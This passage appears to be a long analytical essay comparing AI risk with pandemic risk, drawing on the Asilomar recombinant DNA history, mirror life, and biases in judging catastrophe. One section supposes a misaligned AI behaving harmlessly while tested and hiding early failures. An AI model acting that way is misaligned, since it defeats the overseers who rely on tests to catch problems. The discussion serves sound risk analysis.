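The policy researcher David Manheim thinks comparing the two risks does more harm than good. His essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, which was online by late 2024, describes three large differences between them.

The first concerns what each hazard can attack. A pathogen attacks its hosts' bodies, which change little, have long-evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computers, courts, politics, infrastructure and the economy, few of which evolved or were designed to withstand attack. Readers objected that pathogens can also strike crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would hardly call their field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have reliable ways to find answers, such as laboratory tests and trials, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without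 deploying it.

Manheim also compares the ways to limit the damage. For pandemics, governments have partly effective systems, an international ban on biological weapons, and health budgets that Manheim puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year, though most of that money must go to ordinary medical care. Decades of work have made laboratory accidents less common. For AI, Manheim counted at most a few thousand people working on the problem and perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and there are almost no tested methods.

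The last difference is in standards. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases and know where to send the reports. Biology researchers mostly follow safety rules because the rules also protect them. Manheim wrote that AI had no body to receive reports and no required standards, and that many researchers opposed having any.

This part of the essay is now out of date. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit starting in January 2027. Regulation is still further along in biology, because laboratories that handle dangerous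 pathogens work to common standards, while under the California law each company writes its own framework. There is also no treaty against dangerous AI like the one against biological weapons.

### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, did not dispute most of these differences but thought that Manheim was asking the wrong question. Byrnes argued that whether the similarities between two things are more compelling than the differences depends on the topic, and used himself and Manheim as an example. The two are almost identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels, but probably not in one about favourite films. He thought the same was true of biological risk and AI.

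Byrnes worried that people would use the essay to dismiss good arguments, and gave two examples. In one, someone argues that the world may fail to protect itself even after a serious AI accident, because it has done so little about pandemics since Covid. In the other, someone claims that spreading knowledge is always good, and a critic asks whether that includes a recipe for a new pandemic. "AI is not like biology" answers neither point. The first concerns how governments respond to warnings. The second is a counterexample to a claim about all knowledge, so it would work even if AI and pathogens had nothing in common.

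Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners could keep the similarities and differences separate, but said that people in public debates were not. In Manheim's experience, they either make the comparison carefully and discuss the relevant differences, or make a bad analogy. Barnett (2024) similarly complains in *Against most AI risk analogies* that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that the analogies suggest a specific, credible model of AI where none exists. Another commenter defended a quick comparison as the fastest way to explain the risk to a beginner. Byrnes added that nobody can explain anything without analogies, since even "AI runs on computer chips" makes listeners think of other things that run on chips.

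By the end, Manheim and Byrnes nearly agreed. Manheim accepted "we have seen from COVID-19 that we need to intervene early", which makes the purpose of the comparison explicit, but objected to the bare claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. Manheim also offered to change the title to say that biorisk is *often* an unhelpful analogy, which Byrnes called an improvement. Byrnes's point about logic is right, and Bartha's conditions require the same thing. Manheim's point is about how people behave, and neither offered evidence for it beyond personal experience.

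### Which differences matter

The table applies Manheim's three differences, and three that the essay leaves out, to each argument.

| Difference | Priority argument | Permission argument | Rescue argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do harm in more ways | Supports premise 2 | Defeats nothing | Makes hurrying riskier |
| People know more about limiting pandemics | Weakens premise 3 | Defeats nothing | Weakens premise 3 |
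| Biology has firmer standards | Defeats nothing | Leaves it unclear how a developer could earn approval | Weakens premise 3 |
| An AI system might plan | Supports premise 2, weakens premise 3 | Makes safety tests less reliable | Weakens premise 2 |
| AI is itself the useful product | Defeats nothing | Could defeat premise 2 | Defeats nothing |
| The most capable AI needs large data centres | Supports premise 3 | Makes a ban easier to enforce | Makes delay more practical |

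Most of the differences Manheim identifies make AI look worse than biology, so they don't support dismissing the priority argument. The exception is the lack of tested methods for AI. A government that gives pandemics priority can buy vaccines and monitor sewage, but what it should do about AI is less obvious. This weakens the premise that early preparation would help but doesn't refute it, because research into better methods is also preparation. It does refute the stronger claim that governments should copy their pandemic plans for AI, but the 2023 statement doesn't make that claim.

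The lack of agreed safety standards for AI is mainly a practical problem for the permission argument. A virologist whose project fails a safety review can improve the containment and apply again. An AI developer has no comparable test to pass, so a rule of "no permission until it is safe" could become a permanent ban. Supporters of the rule may accept that outcome, but they should state this openly.

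Manheim's objections mostly don't apply to the rescue argument, since the essay explicitly leaves out how the two risks interact. But existing health systems and laboratory rules weaken the third premise by lowering the risk of waiting, and the rarity of attackers may lower it further. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Manheim says people should first ask about terrorism "why there is so little of it".

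The most important difference missing from Manheim's list is that an AI system might plan. A virus evolves, but it cannot notice that scientists are testing it and behave harmlessly until they finish. A misaligned system might do that, or might avoid the small, early failures that would alert people, as early cases alert them to an epidemic. Preparations modelled on disease control would then fail when people needed them. Planning also undermines the rescue argument's second premise, because the ability that helps a system defeat a pathogen could also help it defeat its makers. A vaccine can have side effects, but it has no goals of its own. This difference matters much less for misuse, where a human attacker does the planning with either technology.

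Another omitted difference could weaken the permission argument. A pandemic pathogen is an unwanted result of research, whereas a more capable AI system is what the customer wants. Regulators weigh benefits as well as dangers, and may approve a drug that kills one patient in ten if the disease would kill nine in ten. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases could therefore reject the premise that danger to others is enough to stop a project. But the patient agrees to take the drug and would probably die without it, while humanity as a whole is not dying and most people have not been asked whether they accept the risk from AI. To defeat the permission argument, the benefits would have to be large enough to justify imposing the risk on people who refuse it, which is much harder to show.

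The size of the facilities involved may make AI easier to control than synthetic biology. A small laboratory can work on dangerous pathogens without attracting much attention, but training the most capable AI systems takes data centres that use as much electricity as a town, which a government can find and inspect. This advantage lasts only until training ends, because anyone who steals or downloads a finished model can copy it.

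## Biology's record of restraint as a precedent

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and they mostly agree about what happened. Some take it as proof that scientists can stop risky work and agree on rules for it, while others take it as proof that experts exaggerate the dangers of new technology, because the disaster the biologists feared never came.

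### An experiment on hold

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of the DNA would come from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the project at a summer workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack was afraid that the virus's genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and was used in laboratories everywhere. He feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped.

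Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in humans. It could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and many people already had antibodies to it because some batches of early polio vaccine had accidentally contained it. Berg asked colleagues for their opinions and postponed the next step because he could not say that the risk was zero.

The work had become much easier by 1973, when the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference about a method for joining DNA from any two organisms. Those present asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy appointed a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA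 from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research. Many scientists grumbled, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

### Rules that loosened

About 150 scientists from 15 countries came to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium, along with some lawyers and journalists. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the lawsuits the scientists might face if their organisms hurt anyone. The prospect frightened many of them into wanting rules by the next day. The organisers stayed up drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter.

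*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most of the work resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench for the safest experiments, and needed airlocks, showers and filtered air for the riskiest permitted ones. The statement also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, still had to wait. The organisers expected to revise the rules as they learned more.

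The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made its own version of the rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the political fight that followed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended allowing the research with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, and none passed.

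That same year, experts at a workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous one. The NIH relaxed its rules considerably at the end of 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Biologists had also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so combining genes from different species was less novel than it had seemed.

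### Does the absence of disaster show that the fear was exaggerated?

People who think the danger from AI is overblown can use this history as follows:

1. In 1974 leading experts feared a disaster from a new technology, although they had hardly any data.
2. Researchers then used the technology millions of times, and no disaster happened.
3. The experts who fear AI also have hardly any data.

They conclude that the fear of AI is probably exaggerated too.

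The first premise overstates how alarmed the biologists were. In 2015 Berg recalled that the committee's members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. If someone puts the chance of disaster at 1% and asks for a short delay, the absence of a disaster doesn't prove them wrong. The colleagues who said there was no risk at all still made the better prediction.

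The clean record has three possible explanations: the risk was small, the precautions worked, or everyone was lucky. The precautions cannot explain much of it. If they had been preventing disasters, some should have occurred after the NIH relaxed them, when far more people were doing the experiments.

Luck is harder to rule out from the record alone. If each experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, three million experiments would all go well only about 5% of the time. At one in ten million, the figure would be about 74%. The better evidence that the risk was small comes from what biologists learned about how weak laboratory bacteria are and about natural gene exchange. This evidence covers the experiments actually done. It supports much weaker conclusions about work with highly dangerous microbes, which the Asilomar statement had put off, so it gives no reason to stop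 worrying about engineered pandemics.

It also doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to worry in 1974. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued the rules, argues that anyone judging the Asilomar conference should ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits, because nobody there knew about either. According to Distillations magazine, Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again. He said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again. In 2007 he said the group had overestimated the risks, but that caution had still been sensible without data.

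The step from recombinant DNA to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safe because of facts about bacteria that have no counterpart in AI. Without those facts, the argument is only that experts' early fears tend to be wrong, which one example cannot establish. Leaded petrol is an example of the opposite, since the doctors who warned against it in the 1920s were right.

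### Does the pause show that AI researchers could do the same?

People who want AI developers to slow down take a different lesson:

1. Biologists stopped promising research because of an unproven danger, and everyone complied.
2. They then agreed on rules under which the research could safely resume.
3. AI researchers are in a similar position.

If so, AI researchers could stop and agree on rules too.

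The first premise is true, but the biologists did not give up much. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered a few types of experiment, while other research in molecular biology continued. The scientists who proposed it had kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, examined the third premise for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) took features that make work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed and checked whether Asilomar had shared them. It had shared many. The danger was fairly new and hard to assess, a mistake might have been too disastrous to learn from, and most of the precautions would have been useless if the danger wasn't real. But there were two big differences. Many of the most respected people in the field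 were worried about recombinant DNA and led the response, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk in 2015. The scientists at Asilomar were also dealing with experiments they could do immediately, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least 15 years away.

Both differences have shrunk since then. Safety researchers at the leading companies now give some of the loudest warnings, and Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Asilomar is therefore a closer precedent for AI now than it was when Grace wrote about it.

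Grace also asked whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the harm from one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers had believed. The second premise is unproven because the rules were never tested against a real catastrophe.

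It is also unclear whether the scientists would have given up the research if it had looked much more dangerous. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority thought that nobody should ever restrict science. They also tended to think other people's experiments were risky and their own safe. Pollack, whose phone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short delay and tolerable precautions, but little evidence that they would abandon their field.

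### Other scientists who feared the worst

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from late 2023, compares recombinant DNA with four other cases.

| Case | What people feared | How scientists judged the risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | A bomb sets the atmosphere on fire | Calculation | They went ahead |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–75 | New pathogens | Opinion, with few data | They paused, then set rules |
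| Particle collider, 1999 | Exotic matter or a black hole destroys the earth | Calculation and astronomical evidence | They went ahead |
| Messages to aliens, since about 2005 | Hostile aliens learn of the earth | No agreed method | No agreement, and some people sent messages |
| AI, since 1951 | Machines take control | No agreed method | Development continues |

In the three cases where nobody could calculate the risk, some scientists called for a moratorium, but only the biologists got one. This record gives little support to the expectation that scientists will hold back when they are unsure. But it includes only the cases the author could find. None of them ended in disaster, but that isn't reassuring, because if a project had destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to record it.

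Scientists have put few limits on an acceptable risk of extinction. Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere were above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another leader, later insisted that ignition was impossible. For the collider, one group of physicists described a bound of two in a hundred million as safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this amounted to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he might accept a risk as high as 2% in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions.

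The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is higher than any of these limits. It also has much weaker support than Compton's figure, which came with calculations from well-understood physics. People can set a limit without measuring the risk precisely, but AI Impacts found hardly any attempts to say what risk from AI would be too high.

### How AI borrowed Asilomar

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre and published the Asilomar AI Principles. The venue was chosen deliberately, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. But the principles listed general aims for AI, whereas the biologists had named particular experiments that people should not do. A funder then enforced the biologists' rules.

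In March 2023 the institute published an open letter that resembled the 1974 letter more closely. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, started an AI company the same year.

The 2026 calls for restraint came from inside the AI industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

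The biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules partly to keep Congress out, and they succeeded. The AI employees calling for a slowdown are instead asking the government to step in, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Competing companies also cannot make agreements as freely as university scientists could. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement.

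### What Asilomar left out

Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, complained that the conference looked only at experiments the participants wanted to do. It ignored commercial uses and misuse. The narrow scope was deliberate, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer later explained that there was too little time and that human genetic engineering was still too speculative. Berg and Baltimore both thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

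They may both be right, which is a problem for people who want to copy Asilomar. The scientists could agree because they discussed only what they controlled, such as airlocks and bacterial strains. They did not control what armies or companies would do with the technology. Money was also already involved. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) examines how efforts to patent recombinant DNA overlapped with the moratorium.

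*Getting democracy wrong* (2024) makes a similar complaint about the AI principles. It argues that they promote longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and that the process behind them limits public involvement and strengthens the industry's control over its own regulation. The charge of narrowness applies more to the process than to the content, since the 2017 list covers autonomous weapons and the sharing of wealth. It applies less to the 2026 proposals, because laws would at least go through elected legislatures.

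None of the Cambridge board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA when the city appointed them, but they recommended almost the same rules as the NIH. This is a small piece of evidence against the fear scientists sometimes have that the public would ban whatever it doesn't understand.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a newer example of restraint among biologists. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

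*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The paper's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates. Some of the authors had spent years working towards such organisms, according to an article by two of the 38 in Think Global Health, and Nielsen notes that many publicly gave up that work.

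The warning about mirror bacteria came at least ten years before anyone could build one. Grace had looked for such early action in the Asilomar case and not found it. There was also more reason to avoid learning by trial and error with mirror bacteria than with recombinant DNA. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records the biologist Robert Sinsheimer's objection to recombinant DNA in the 1970s that escaped organisms, unlike the pesticide DDT, would keep multiplying after people stopped making them. His objection proved a poor guide to weakened *E. coli*, but it would apply fully to a mirror bacterium that could thrive outdoors.

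Since then, researchers have mostly agreed that mirror life should be prevented but have struggled to work out how. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone considers it "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is harder than one might think. Mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide how far they may go from single molecules towards a whole cell. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want to ban the research or restrict it heavily. In November 2026 Glickstein still described the policy discussions as emerging.

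The researchers who changed direction made a real sacrifice, but their restraint will not be seriously tested until a laboratory can finish a mirror bacterium and has a reason to want one.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that biologists could agree in 1975 partly because their field was small. AI looks promising by that measure, since only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. But these companies are rivals, and some are in rival countries. Their number could also grow as techniques spread and training a system of a given ability gets cheaper. AI may also increase the number of people able to create mirror life. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to greatly reduce the expertise required, so an agreement among today's experts would no longer cover everyone who could do it.

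The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants, but AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who want better systems soon. Governments could still gain similar leverage by controlling access to data centres and advanced chips. The moratorium also worked without enforcement, so a short pause may not need a common funder.

Recombinant DNA had almost no commercial value in 1975, and mirror bacteria have none today. Berg believed people later lost interest in banning the research because they saw it could make money. That is a bad sign for a ban on advanced AI, which is already a huge business, but less so for safety rules. Biotechnology companies did not have to follow the NIH rules, but they followed them more carefully than most universities because they had money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. AI companies might do the same if the rules cost them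 little compared with a lawsuit or a public scandal.

Biologists could also keep working while taking precautions. They put off a few experiments, did others in the meantime, and then switched to weakened bacteria that served their purposes almost as well. AI developers have no proven substitute of this kind. They can limit a system's tools or internet access, but customers pay for a system that can do a lot on its own.

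Finally, the biologists knew how their moratorium would end. In their 1974 letter, they called for a conference early the next year, and the dispute was about questions that experiments could answer, such as whether a laboratory bacterium survives in the gut. An AI pause could also have an end date, but researchers do not yet agree on what test result would show that resuming is safe.

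## Calling a catastrophe unimaginable

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 could describe the disaster they feared, in which altered bacteria escaped and spread cancer. People who dismiss the risk from AI often say nobody has given them a comparable story, and some critics say the same about extinction from engineered pandemics. They might call such a disaster unimaginable. That word can express three claims, and only one bears directly on probability.

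### What the word can mean

People who call a catastrophe unimaginable sometimes mean that the harm is too great to take in. Nobody can grieve for 800 million people one at a time, or feel how much worse that is than 80 million. This limit on human feeling has no bearing on whether the deaths will happen. Losses that are hard to take in have happened before. In a passage quoted in *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, Toby Ord writes that the great bubonic plagues killed 25% to 50% of the people in the regions they reached.

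Calling a catastrophe unimaginable may also mean that the speaker cannot picture how it would happen. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for teaching machine learning online, wrote *Existential Risk?* (2023) a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ng respected several of the signatories but admitted, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, Cristianini thought that such wording was bound to create alarm and that the statement should be more specific. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong.

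The strongest claim is that every story ending in extinction contains a step that cannot happen, which would make the probability zero. Informed critics rarely go that far. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but not impossible. Most critics therefore need to explain why being unable to picture extinction is evidence that it is unlikely.

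### When a failed search is evidence

The argument might run as follows:

1. A person has looked for a path from the technology to extinction and has not found a convincing one.
2. If there were such a path, that person would probably have found it.

The conclusion is that there is probably no such path, so extinction is unlikely. Whether the argument works depends almost entirely on the second premise. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a path exists, then looks for one and finds nothing. The table uses invented figures to show what they should believe afterwards.

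| The search | Chance of finding a path if one exists | Chance that a path exists, after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Long, by someone who knows the field | 80% | 17% |
| Brief | 10% | 47% |
| Long, but any path depends on a fact nobody has discovered | 0% | 50% |

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch that October, Ng reported spending months seeking out people who were worried. They described someone using AI to make a biological weapon, and an AI system inadvertently wiping out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that such things could happen. Ng could no more prove that AI won't cause extinction than that radio waves from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here.

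By then people had offered paths to extinction, and Ng now objected instead that they were too vague to assess. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims extinction is likely. It is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely, because Ng's expertise covers only part of the question. Ng knows machine learning as well as almost anyone, but a biologist is better placed to judge whether a pathogen made with AI could kill everyone.

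Richards and colleagues searched more systematically. They listed three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and changing its environment. They concluded that AI in 2023 could do none of these on its own. It depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a superintelligent system would presumably keep alive the people it needed. The system could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. People could intervene at each stage of that transition.

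This is useful evidence about the near future from people who know the field, but it is less reassuring about later decades. People could intervene at each stage, but they may not want to, because companies profit from automating work. A list of past extinctions can also miss a new kind of danger. The argument covers only a rogue superintelligence, and Richards and colleagues accept that people could cause mass deaths by misusing much weaker systems.

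The argument fails completely if the danger would come from something nobody knows yet. Nielsen imagines telling a person who has never seen fire about a substance that feeds itself, moves very fast and can blacken an area the size of a country. The description would sound ludicrous. *The four pillars*, a plan for defending against engineered pathogens, gives the recent example of mirror bacteria, which most lists of dangerous pathogens would probably have left out because the lists cover known types such as viruses and fungi.

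Some people argue that a truly disastrous substance or organism would have appeared by now. Nielsen discusses this argument using Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice that is solid at room temperature freezes all the water it touches, including the oceans. According to the argument, such ice would already have formed if it were possible, because water molecules have been colliding at random for billions of years. Nielsen accepts that this makes an accident unlikely, but not that it rules out someone designing the ice. Adamala and colleagues explain that evolution could not have produced mirror bacteria, for example, because it proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. The absence of these bacteria from nature is therefore no evidence about what they would do if a laboratory made them.

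None of this makes an unknown danger likely. The estimate in the last row of the table stays at 50% only because the person started there. Someone who started at 1% would stay at 1% unless they had some other reason to go higher.

### What imagining does to a probability

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even to someone who has learned nothing new about it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the coming US presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other group did. In a second experiment, people imagined a college football team having a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game.

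The effect can reverse if the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read about symptoms that are harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Some students in each group also tried to imagine having the symptoms. The students then rated their chance of catching the disease on a ten-point scale. Compared with students who had only read about the same symptoms, those who had imagined the easy ones rated their chance higher, and those who had tried to imagine the difficult ones rated it lower.

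Someone who tries to picture an AI catastrophe and finds it difficult may judge it less likely than if they had never tried. A pandemic is easier to picture because almost everyone remembers Covid. This may partly explain why Americans rate a pandemic as a more likely cause of extinction than AI, though no poll has tested this explanation.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even to experts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations that year. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the break and 0.47%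 for the invasion and break. This is the conjunction fallacy, since an invasion followed by a break is only one of the ways a break could happen. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the longer story felt more plausible.

People can make the same mistake with stories about catastrophe. A story with seven steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has a 21% chance of coming true. An eighth such step lowers the chance to 17%, although the extra detail may make the story more convincing.

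Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found a related effect when people split an event into parts. They asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Judging accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately raised the total for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%. According to support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

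Natural causes actually accounted for about 92% of deaths and unnatural causes for about 8%. Splitting each category into parts therefore made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. If an estimate of catastrophic risk rises after someone lists the possible routes to disaster, the rise alone doesn't show whether the estimate has become more accurate.

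Leaving possibilities off a list can mislead people too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the six named causes, that share should have risen to about 47% to cover them, but it rose only to 14%. Someone who has heard and rejected two weak stories about AI catastrophe may similarly give too little weight to routes that nobody has mentioned.

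Most of these experiments used students and ordinary events, so nobody knows how large the effects are when people judge the risk of extinction. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for separate causes added up to slightly less than their median for all causes together, so people used to working with probabilities may resist the effect of splitting an event into parts. A vivid scenario can mislead people as badly as failing to think of one. It helps to judge each step of a scenario separately, and then ask how many other scenarios could end the same way. Ten independent routes with a 0.5% chance each give a combined chance of almost 5%, even if each one sounds far-fetched.

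A biological threat can sound more plausible than it is. In *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"*, Holm describes a scenario that appears in much of the literature, in which an amateur "biohacker" designs a new pathogen in a suburban garage, produces it in quantity and spreads it without falling ill or making anyone suspicious. Holm calls these powers partly mythical, because writers who describe them ignore how hard the laboratory work is. Writers also keep repeating the same few experiments, including one on a mouse virus that they extend in imagination to a human disease. A reader who meets the same story in a dozen articles may find it easier to picture without having any more evidence for it. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and found their answers more reassuring than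 the headlines, because biological weapons are difficult to make.

### Secret scenarios and published ones

Scenarios for an AI catastrophe are easy to find. The Batch's *Bengio, Too, Is Anxious About AI* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, published an account in 2023 of how people might build rogue AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* in 2026. Writers can be fairly open about these scenarios because knowing that an AI system might deceive its makers doesn't help a reader build one. They become vaguer when a scenario involves a weapon, and many AI scenarios involve a pathogen.

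Biosecurity specialists often withhold their worst scenarios as information hazards. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that non-experts are told to stay away from the subject, and that cries of "Info hazard!" shut down discussion without explanation. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), writes in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that researchers have repeatedly overturned assumptions about how dangerous a pathogen could be. He gives a few examples from the Soviet weapons programme that are already public, and says he won't describe the others.

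Secrecy of this kind is reasonable, but it protects bad arguments as well as good ones. An optimist could just as easily claim to know of a perfect defence that is too sensitive to describe. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 2% chance that a danger is real, and then hears that a specialist has a frightening scenario but can't share it. Suppose also that the specialist would say this 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because only a small group has had the chance to find the flaw. The outsider should then raise the estimate to 3%. If the specialist instead publishes the scenario and critics fail to refute it, which would happen 90% of the time for a real danger but only 20% of the time for an imaginary one, the outsider should go from 2% to about 8%. These figures are invented, but secrecy will usually weaken an argument in this way, even if the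 person making it is honest and competent.

Independent reviewers could provide some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents. A sceptical biologist with a security clearance could examine the scenario in private and publish only a verdict. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer rely only on people who were already worried.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed version of the complaint about biology. In *Exaggerating the risks part 13*, he says it was hard to get effective altruists to state directly what the threat is supposed to be. Some told him the details were an information hazard, and turned down his suggestion that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA. So he went through the published case for Ord's 1 in 30 estimate, looking for a mechanism that could end in existential catastrophe.

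Thorstad found familiar facts about smaller dangers. Ord describes gain-of-function research and a series of laboratory escapes, and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of 1918 or worse. But nobody thinks a pandemic like the one in 1918 has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation. A thousand-page report that the US government commissioned on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research didn't mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1% of humanity.

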